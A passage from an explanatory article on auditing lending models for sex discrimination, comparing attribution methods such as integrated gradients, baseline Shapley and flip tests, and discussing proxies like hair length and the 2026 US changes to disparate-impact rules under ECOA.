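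The objection applies more strongly to integrated gradients than to the flip test. A man with a given woman's record may be rare, but integrated gradients also uses values between the two sexes, such as 0.5, which nobody has. With 50 steps between a woman and a man, 49 of the 50 points where the software usually measures slopes have such a value. This is harmless with the same-person baseline, but with other baselines of the opposite sex, the attribution can depend on how the model treats these impossible inputs. The incomes along the line are less of a concern because real applicants usually have similar ones.

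### Repeating the calculation with other baselines

The next check is to repeat integrated gradients with several baseline applicants of the opposite sex, for example with low, average and high incomes. Each baseline requires about 50 more gradient evaluations per applicant. The lender's formula passes this check because changing the baseline man's income never changes the sign of a woman's attribution to sex.

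The formula s(1 − 2u) fails this check. For a man with an income of 0.75, the attribution to sex is +0.25 if the baseline is a woman with no income, −0.5 if she has his income and −0.75 if she has the highest income. When the signs differ, the effect of sex changes direction at some income within this range. No single figure describes it well, so the auditor should plot the flip-test results against income.

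Agreement between baselines is worthless if they all have the person's own sex, since the attribution to sex is then always zero. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a loan refusal with a baseline that matches the applicant on features they can't change, such as age, so that the explanation covers only things they can change. That is useful to the applicant, but an auditor who used the same baseline to test for age discrimination would never find any.

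### Baseline Shapley

Baseline Shapley, which Sundararajan and Najmi describe in the same paper, never uses a value between the baseline's and the person's. Let v(S) be the score of a record that has the person's values for the features in a set S and the baseline's values for the rest. With n features, the attribution to feature i is

BSᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the effect of switching feature i from the baseline's value to the person's. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S switch before i does.

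For a binary attribute, this is a weighted average of flip tests on mixtures of the two records. With only sex and income, there are two mixtures, each weighted one half. For the woman with an income of 0.8 and a baseline man with the mean income, the two flips give −0.9 and −1.3. Their average is −1.1, the same as the result from integrated gradients.

The table compares the methods on this case and on three earlier formulas. The flip test column gives the person's actual score minus their score when their sex is switched.

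| Formula | Person | Baseline | Flip test | Integrated gradients | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's | woman, income 0.8 | man, 0.4 | −1.3 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| s(1 − s)u | man, income 1 | woman, 0 | 0 | −1/6 | 0 |
| s(1 − 2u) | man, income 1 | woman, 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| min(s, u) | man, income 0.8 | woman, 0 | +0.8 | 0 | +0.4 |

Baseline Shapley avoids the false alarm that integrated gradients produces for s(1 − s)u. If baseline Shapley gives s an attribution of zero and integrated gradients doesn't, the auditor should suspect that the difference comes from the model's behaviour at values of s between 0 and 1.

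For s(1 − 2u), integrated gradients and baseline Shapley both miss the effect of s that the flip test detects, so two attribution methods can agree and both be misleading. Baseline Shapley has an advantage because the auditor can look at the separate changes of +1 and −1 from flipping s before averaging them.

The number of model runs in an exact calculation doubles with each feature that differs between the person and the baseline. If 20 features differ, there are 2²⁰ mixtures, so the calculation takes about a million runs for one applicant. Software usually samples random orders instead. Each sampled order takes two runs if the auditor only needs the attribution to sex.

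For images, Sundararajan and Najmi consider the straight line more realistic. With a black baseline, it passes through darker versions of the picture, whereas Baseline Shapley is likely to use patchworks of black and original pixels. For a column that holds only 0 or 1, the mixtures are more realistic than the line. (Readers who check the paper's example of min(x₁, x₂) will find attributions of 2.5 and −1.5 at the input (5, 1) with a baseline of zeros. The paper's own definition gives 0.5 each.)

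An auditor who uses SHAP software instead should find out how it fills in missing features. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression. The model used three of its ten inputs, and sex was not one of them. A form of SHAP that averages over patients with similar values still gave non-zero attributions to the seven unused inputs, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero. In an audit, the non-zero attribution to sex could lead to a false accusation of disparate treatment.

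Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo compared integrated gradients with Baseline Shapley on simulated data. They trained neural networks on 10,000 records generated from a known formula and computed both kinds of attribution for 100 records. When each input had a separate effect in the formula, the two methods' attributions for the trained network differed only slightly. The methods differed more on a formula with interactions, including a maximum and an absolute value, but the differences were not much larger for a network trained on that formula than for the formula itself. They judged the differences "not excessively big" and recommended Baseline Shapley because it also works for tree-based models, which are widely used.

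This is a reasonable recommendation for an audit, but the simulations don't test the main danger, which is a lack of training data along the line from the baseline to the input. All the simulated inputs were continuous, with values spread evenly from −1 to 2, so the networks had training data along the whole line. If one input had been sex, coded as 0 or 1, they would have had no training data between those two values.

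### Quantitative input influence

Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, replace an input with a random value instead of the opposite one. The influence of input i is

ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X with input i drawn at random),

where the random value comes from the data and is independent of the person's other inputs. The quantity Q can be one person's chance of acceptance, a group's approval rate or the gap between two groups.

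In one example, a moving company's software approves 20% of the women who apply. When an analyst gives every woman a random gender, the number approved stays the same, but it rises when the analyst randomises their weight-lifting ability instead. So although the software's decisions correlate with gender, they rely on lifting ability, which the company may be able to defend as a business necessity.

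For one person and a binary attribute, this adds little to the flip test. The woman with an income of 0.8 has a 60% chance of being changed to a man, because 60% of applicants are men. Her score would rise from 0.6 to an average of 1.38, so the influence of sex is −0.78, which is 60% of the −1.3 in the table. If 90% of applicants were men, the influence would be −1.17 for the same woman and model.

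The method is more useful for explaining a gap between groups. Among the 100 applicants above, the lender accepts 50% of the men and none of the women. If the auditor randomises everyone's sex, the expected rates become 30% and 3%. The gap shrinks from 50 percentage points to 27, so sex has an influence of 23 points, and the remaining 27 come from the men's higher incomes.

Datta and colleagues also randomise several inputs together, because changing one often has no effect on a decision. In their test on US census data, more than half of 19,537 people had no single input that could change their classification. Similarly, the lender refuses a woman with an income of 0.3, and would still refuse her if she were a man or if her income were 0.6. It would accept a man with an income of 0.6, so changing both inputs would change her decision. Changing one input often changes the score even when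 the decision stays the same, so the auditor should randomise sets of inputs mainly when only decisions are available.

The calculations are fast for most models. For single inputs, they took about a second with logistic regression and tree-based models, and about four to five minutes with a kernel support vector machine. They used 37,000 samples, which is enough to estimate an influence to within 0.01 with about 95% confidence.

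### Retraining without the attribute

The most demanding check is to retrain the model without the sex column. The auditor needs the training data and the developer's code. Because two training runs can differ by chance, the auditor should train several models with the column and several without it.

Datta and colleagues did this for classifiers that predicted income or past arrests. The table shows the gap in positive classification rates between genders and gender's influence on individual outcomes.

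| Classifier | Gap with gender as an input | Gap without it | Influence with it | Influence without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic regression | 0.286 | 0.295 | 0.036 | 0 |
| Income, decision tree | 0.302 | 0.377 | 0.023 | 0 |
| Arrests, logistic regression | 0.298 | 0.301 | 0.135 | 0 |
| Arrests, decision tree | 0.335 | 0.228 | 0.116 | 0 |

Removing gender always brought its influence to zero, but the gap could rise, fall or stay about the same. A gap that remains after retraining therefore doesn't show that the original model ignored gender. Suppose the lender retrains on income alone and accepts everyone with an income of at least 0.5. It would accept 50% of the men and 5% of the women among the 100 applicants, so the gap would shrink only from 50 points to 45. Yet the flip test showed that the original model's decision depended on gender for 32 applicants.

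Retraining the model without the column is a better test of whether the lender needed it. If accuracy hardly falls, the lender will find it hard to argue that sex was necessary for predicting repayment.

Retraining is a poor way to find out how the original model reached its decisions, because models with the same predictions can rely on different features. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of such models on 20 datasets and found that 76.8% differed in at least one of their three most important features. The problem is worse when features are collinear, meaning that one can be predicted from others by a linear formula. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of collinear features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If the data include both sex and a title such as Mr or Ms, one training run may produce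 a model that relies mostly on sex, and the next a model that relies mostly on the title. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over several models. The average gives a more stable estimate of what the training procedure tends to produce, but the applicants' complaint is about one particular model.

A network can also infer a missing attribute from its other inputs. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, trained networks to classify photographs of faces while equalising the rate of positive predictions between groups. The networks did not receive gender as an input, but in one case a simple classifier could recover it from their last layer with 98% accuracy. Gender is much easier to infer from a face than from most loan files, so the accuracy would probably be lower for a lender's model. Shrinking the weights attached to sex after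 training, as Chang and Shokri did, prevents the model from relearning the attribute.

### What attributions cannot reveal

An auditor cannot reliably answer some questions about a model from its attributions, however carefully they are computed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, published in PNAS in January 2024, proves this for methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. The theorems assume continuous inputs and a moderately rich class of possible models, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

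Suppose someone uses attributions to answer a yes-or-no question about how the model responds to small changes in a person's data, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise the score. In the worst case, no rule for turning attributions into answers beats random guessing. If a rule is right 80% of the time when the answer is yes, then for some models it is right at most 20% of the time when the answer is no.

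An attribution doesn't show whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the score. Consider two models that use only income, with an applicant who earns 0.8 and a baseline of 0. One model's score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as income goes from 0 to 0.8, and then keeps rising. The other's rises from 0 to 1.2 at an income of 0.7, falls to 1 at 0.8 and keeps falling. By completeness, income gets +1 in both cases, but a small raise would help the applicant under the first model and hurt them under the second.

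The failure occurs with trained networks as well as invented formulas, as the paper's tests on networks using tabular data and images also often gave near-random results.

The theorems don't apply to the gradient at the person's own record, because it isn't complete. The gradient correctly shows whether a small change to a feature would raise or lower the model's output, but not whether a large change would. A more general solution is to define the question precisely and run the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, the auditor can enter slightly higher incomes to find out whether a raise would help. To test the effect of sex, the auditor can use the flip test, which needs only one extra run.

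Sex coded as 0 or 1 isn't a continuous input, and the auditor can answer their question from its attribution with the same-person baseline. With other baselines, a binary attribute can cause similar trouble. Sex can get zero attribution for s(1 − 2u), even though the output depends on it, and can raise a false alarm for s(1 − s)u, which is 0 for both sexes.

The theorems concern what one can infer from an attribution, and a method can fail to support such an inference even when every other method agrees with it. Sarpong and Commey instead take the theorems to mean that attribution methods must disagree.

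### How often methods disagree, and whether they find known bias

Attribution methods often disagree in practice. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites work by Krishna and colleagues in which integrated gradients, KernelSHAP and LIME frequently contradicted each other on four real datasets. KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP that relies on sampling, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs for random variations of a record. Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction in Krishna and colleagues' work was below 0.5, where 1 means both ranked the features in the same order.

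*XALIGN* (2026) applied LIME and two versions of SHAP to the German Credit dataset. The three methods showed similar patterns for loan duration, loan amount and checking account status, but their attributions for some features differed in size or even direction.

How a developer prepares a column can affect an attribution as much as the choice of method. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept the classifier fixed and replaced exact ages with age bands. The predicted class changed for only 0.8% to 5.8% of people, depending on the test, but for 45% to 94% the class stayed the same while the SHAP attribution to age changed a great deal. Banding alters both the person's age and the ages in the background data, so part of the change in attribution is another effect of the baseline. An auditor looking into age discrimination should therefore use ages in the form the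 model normally receives. The paper also found that LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP when the same calculation was repeated.

When attribution methods give conflicting results for sex or age, the auditor can change that attribute in the input and see whether the model's output changes. Going with the majority of the methods doesn't help, because they may be measuring different things.

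A stricter test checks whether a method detects bias that researchers know is there. Datta and colleagues gave people random postcodes, then assigned a negative outcome to every member of the protected group in some postcodes. As they increased the share of these postcodes, the measured influence of gender on the outcomes rose almost in proportion. This is encouraging, although the bias was obvious and gender was an explicit input. Attributions to an attribute can also be small even when the model relies on it, and Popoola and Sheppard warn that people can exploit this to conceal discrimination.

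*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) tested whether explanations could help people rank hate-speech classifiers by bias. Of the six methods, those that did well included attention, which uses the weights a language model gives to different words, and occlusion, which removes a word and runs the model again. Occlusion is the closest of the six to a flip test. Integrated gradients was not among them. Also, a method that finds bias in a text classifier may not find it in a credit model.

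## Proxies, and what a legal claim requires

Suppose the lender deletes the column for sex and retrains its model. The new model uses income u and a column h, which is 1 for applicants with short hair in their identity photograph and 0 for everyone else:

F(u, h) = −1 + 2u + 1.3h.

At every income, h is 1 for 90% of men and 10% of women. The model doesn't take sex as an input, so integrated gradients can't attribute anything to sex and a flip test can't flip it. But h adds an average of 1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17 to men's scores and 1.3 × 0.1 = 0.13 to women's, so men score 1.04 more on average than women with the same income. With an income of 0.8, a short-haired man scores 1.9 and a long-haired woman scores 0.6, the same scores that a man and a woman with that income got under the original formula.

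The attributions are still useful if the auditor can learn the applicants' sex from another source. If the baseline for everyone is a long-haired person with the mean income, short-haired applicants get +1.3 for h and the rest get 0. The gap between the men's and women's mean attributions is then 1.04 for h. For income it is 0.5, since the men's mean income is 0.5 and the women's is 0.25. Hair length accounts for about two thirds of the total gap of 1.54.

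### When is a column a proxy?

The attribution to h measures how far hair length moved a score. It doesn't show that hair length carries information about sex, because showing that requires data on both hair length and sex. A correlation with sex is also not enough reason to object to a column, since income is correlated with sex in these files too.

A better test is whether h helps predict repayment once sex is known. The auditor can compare repayment by short-haired and long-haired men with similar incomes, then do the same for women. If hair length makes no difference to repayment within either sex, it was useful to the model only because it indicates sex.

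A useless column can get a large weight. Suppose that being a man adds 1.65 points in the training data and hair length has no effect, and ignore the link between sex and income. Of every 100 applicants, 58 have short hair, and 54 of those (93%) are men. Of the 42 with long hair, 6 (14%) are men. A linear model without a sex column will therefore give h a weight of about 1.65 × (0.93 − 0.14) = 1.3. If the auditor puts the sex column back and retrains the model, the weight on h should fall to about zero. If it stays near 1.3, h predicts repayment in its own right, even though it also disadvantages women.

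Proxies are harder to find when there are many weak ones. If 26 columns each contributed 0.04 to the gap, the total would be the same 1.04, but an auditor reading the attributions one column at a time would probably see nothing worth reporting.

### Networks that infer gender

A neural network can combine weak clues of this kind internally. In a 2022 study by Lohaus and colleagues, face classifiers did this with gender. Their training penalized unequal rates of positive predictions. For 71 of 72 combinations of label (such as smiling or attractive) and protected attribute, a stronger penalty tended to make the attribute easier to recover from the network's last layer.

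To find out what the networks did with this information, Lohaus and colleagues built another network with two output heads. A head is a final layer that turns the network's internal features into a number. One head, f, scored the label, and the other, g, predicted gender. They then combined the two:

F(x) = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂.

This network explicitly adjusts each score according to the gender it infers. Both heads are linear functions of the same internal features, so their weights can be added to make a single head. The resulting network has the same architecture as an ordinary one, so the adjustment is no longer visible in the architecture.

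Lohaus and colleagues chose a₁ and a₂ so that F imitated a network trained with the penalty. F and that network agreed about as often as two penalised networks that differed only in their random starting point. Subtracting a multiple of g from a penalised network's score also recovered the decisions of a network trained without the penalty. The penalised networks therefore behaved as if they had added or subtracted points for inferred gender.

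Suppose the lender's model gives everyone a score of −1 + 2u, where u is income, and then adds 0.5 for applicants it classifies as women, which makes the groups' mean scores equal. A woman with an income of 0.8 scores 1.1 and gets the loan, while a man with the same income scores 0.6 and doesn't.

To count the people affected, Lohaus and colleagues replaced each test-set person's g(x) with the median value for the other gender and checked whether the decision changed. In the networks with the most equal outcomes, it changed for up to 30% of people. Retraining a network from a different random start changed only about 7% of decisions. With a different method, which alters some of the training labels instead of adding a penalty, replacing g(x) changed the decision for up to 35% of people. On one task where the penalty had narrowed the gap only from 15 to 10 percentage points, few decisions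 changed, and the researchers couldn't tell whether disparate treatment was occurring.

This is a flip test on an imitation of the network, so it can't prove that a particular person lost out because of gender. But the difference between 30% and 7% is too large to come from random variation in training. The result may not carry over to loan files, and Lohaus and colleagues don't expect it to hold for methods that remove information about the attribute from a network's internal features.

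By linearity, integrated gradients splits each input's attribution in F into a part that comes through f and a part that comes through a₁g. By completeness, the second parts add up to a₁ × (g(x) − g(x′)), the effect of inferred gender relative to the baseline. An auditor could estimate this effect even without a column for sex, though the estimate's accuracy would depend on how closely F matches the real model.

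Later work on tabular data suggests the same. The first of the two bar-exam networks that Germino and colleagues described in 2025 used the protected attribute directly, whereas the face classifiers inferred it.

### Removing sex without strengthening its proxies

Grabowicz and colleagues, also writing in 2022, looked for a way to remove a protected attribute without making its proxies more influential. In their example, a clerk sets interest rates by the rule

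y = β₀ − x₁ − z,

where x₁ is salary and z is race, coded so that White applicants pay less. The clerk ignores the applicant's postcode, x₂. If a developer trains a model on the clerk's decisions but leaves out race, the model learns

ŷ = β₀ − x₁ − r·x₂,

where r is the correlation between postcode and race. (This assumes standardised variables and a salary unrelated to the other two.) The developer has obeyed a ban on using race and ended up with a model that penalises people for where they live, which the clerk never did. Grabowicz and colleagues call this induced discrimination.

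Their remedy is to keep race in the training data, so that the model has no reason to use postcode as a substitute, and to average it out afterwards:

ŷ(x) = the average of F(x, z′) over values z′ drawn from the whole population.

Applied to the running example, with 60% men, this gives

0.4(−1 + 2u) + 0.6(−0.5 + 3u) = −0.7 + 2.6u.

A woman and a man with an income of 0.8 now both score 1.38, and the lender accepts both. Anyone with an income of about 0.65 or more reaches the threshold, whereas under the original model men needed 0.5 and women needed 1. Men still score 0.65 more on average, because they earn more. In the hair example, the model would learn 1.65 for sex and nothing for hair, so hair length would still have no influence after the averaging.

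The method preserves the influence the other columns had in the full model. If the clerk had used both race and postcode to disadvantage Black applicants, the averaged model would keep the postcode penalty. Grabowicz and colleagues suggest correcting a tainted input first, for example by modelling salary and averaging race out of it, but somebody has to decide which inputs are tainted. The lender also needs to know the race or sex of the people in its training data.

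The GCIG penalty that Popoola and Sheppard proposed in 2026 makes the opposite choice, since it can weaken the influence of income as well.

### What a US disparate treatment claim needs

A claimant in the United States must identify a protected basis and have evidence either that the decision-maker explicitly used it or that the decision-maker intended to discriminate. Evidence of intent often comes from comparing the claimant with similarly situated people.

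In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) defines the protected bases. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) lists them as race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of certain consumer rights. The list includes two of the four characteristics in Svea Ekonomi's score, sex and age. The other two, place of residence and mother tongue, could each serve as a proxy for national origin.

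Explicit use is the easiest part to prove. Under the CFPB's commentary, age is the only prohibited basis that a statistically sound credit scoring system may include, and it can't count against an elderly applicant. The lender in the running example breaks this rule by including s in its formula. A list of the model's inputs would be enough to show that, and an attribution would add only how much the column lowered a particular applicant's score. Attributions and flip tests matter more for age, because lawfulness depends on the direction of the effect. The invented formula that takes a point off a 65-year-old's score would presumably be unlawful.

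Without such a column, comparisons become important. Lohaus and colleagues quote a 1994 appeals court decision about a pregnant employee, in which the court accepted evidence that similarly situated people without the protected characteristic had "received systematically better treatment". The same-person baseline matches this idea most closely because the two records differ only in sex, whereas a man with the mean income is not similarly situated to a woman who earns twice as much.

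The result depends on which features have to match. Under the hair model, a woman and a man with the same income and hair length get the same score, so matching on both features shows no gap. Matching on income alone shows an average gap of 1.04. Whether hair length should also be matched depends on whether the lender was entitled to consider it, which no calculation can determine.

Attributions are least informative about intent. The attribution to h is 1.3 whether the developer chose hair length to keep women out or a program selected it from 500 columns because it improved accuracy. According to Grabowicz and colleagues, a developer's intentions lie in the learning objective, the method and the selection of features. A claimant would therefore want the records of how h got into the model.

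During its rulemaking, the CFPB declined to specify how much evidence a claimant needs. Lenders' representatives had asked it to confirm that statistical imbalances alone don't establish disparate treatment, and it replied that courts were better placed to decide. How much weight an attribution carries is therefore also unsettled. The two enforcement cases described at the start were disputes over identifiable scoring rules.

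### The 2026 change to US credit rules

GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) reports that the CFPB published its amendment to Regulation B, which implements ECOA, on 22 April 2026, and that it took effect on 21 July. The old commentary said that a neutral practice with a disproportionately negative effect could be unlawful, even without intent to discriminate, unless the lender showed a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet as well. The CFPB deleted this passage and added a statement that ECOA does not provide for an "effects test".

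Disparate treatment remains unlawful, and the new commentary extends the prohibition to some proxies. A neutral criterion violates the Act if it functions as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic.

Under the old commentary, a woman rejected by the hair model could have started from the gap of 1.04, and the lender would have had to justify using hair length. She now has to show that the lender designed or applied h intending to favour men or disadvantage women. If a program picked the column because it improved accuracy and nobody at the lender thought about sex, she probably has no claim under ECOA on the CFPB's reading.

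Opponents raised this problem during the consultation, which drew about 64,500 comments, most of them against the proposal. They argued that liability for effects is especially important for AI-driven credit models, where intent is hard to prove. The CFPB answered that claimants could still challenge proxies and pretexts as disparate treatment, and that liability for effects might discourage lenders from using AI to expand access to credit. It added that Congress had chosen the limit in any case.

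The agency also worried that lenders might consider race or sex to avoid unequal results. Opponents replied that it had given no examples. The networks that Lohaus and colleagues studied show how this could happen unintentionally, since a developer who penalises unequal outcomes may get a model that adjusts scores by inferred gender. However, the researchers enforced equal rates of positive predictions, whereas the old rule let lenders keep an unequal result if they could justify it. Using a model that adjusts scores this way might itself be legally risky under the new commentary, which covers proxies intended to give an advantage as well as those intended to harm.

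### The dispute over what Congress meant

The CFPB's main argument is about the wording of the statutes. When the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, it gave central importance to the phrase "otherwise make unavailable", which describes a result rather than a motive. ECOA only forbids creditors to discriminate "on the basis of" the listed characteristics. The earlier regulation had relied on committee reports instead of the text.

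Those reports are the best evidence on the other side. A 1976 Senate report said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a creditor's practices, and it cited the Supreme Court's leading employment case on disparate impact as a guide. Opponents also point out that the 2015 decision covered a second section of the Fair Housing Act that doesn't mention effects. The CFPB responds that this section contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless without disparate-impact liability, and that ECOA has nothing similar. It counts two federal appeals courts that found such liability under ECOA and two that assumed it without deciding, but considers their reasoning thin. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

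Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The first began on 27 May 2026 in the District of Columbia, as Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule eliminating disparate-impact* (2026) reports. The plaintiffs named in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) include BLDS and SolasAI, two companies that sell fair-lending analysis and so have a commercial interest in the outcome. The plaintiffs argue that Congress intended ECOA to cover disparate impact, according to Mayer Brown (2026), and that the CFPB broke the rules on how agencies make regulations.

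The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit on 29 October in federal court in Massachusetts. Rouzer writes that the suit also challenges the CFPB's new limits on programmes that offer credit to disadvantaged groups. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the suit as widening an ongoing legal battle. The law firm Greenberg Traurig writes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's interpretation.

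Even if the rule survives, it applies only to ECOA. Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and many lenders face them under state law. In September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Massachusetts, restated their position in the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They wrote that their civil rights laws cover practices that discriminate in intent or effect, that getting a loan is among the activities these laws protect, and that federal agencies can't change the laws through rules or memoranda. The guidance creates no new obligations, but a lender that uses something like h in one of these states would be unwise to rely on the federal rule alone.

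Employment law also limits attempts to correct unequal results. A 1991 amendment to the Civil Rights Act bans using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment-related tests, even as affirmative action. Lohaus and colleagues argue that a network that adjusts scores by inferred gender does much the same thing, so many uses of such networks are likely to be unlawful in the United States. Some legal scholars consider it safer to use protected attributes during training than to adjust scores afterwards, while others see any use of racial data with a fairness constraint as evidence of intent.

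### Direct discrimination in the UK and the EU

Intent matters less in Europe. Sargeant and Magnusson point out that direct discrimination in the UK requires no bad motive, so a flip test on an explicit sex column comes closer to resolving the legal question there. The Finnish tribunal's decision against Svea Ekonomi is consistent with this lesser role for intent.

A column such as h would more naturally lead to a claim of indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. In such a claim, the size of the gap and the lender's reasons for using the column both matter. Lohaus and colleagues add that EU law gives organisations more latitude than US law to correct indirect discrimination, so an EU lender may have more freedom to adjust a model that disadvantages women.
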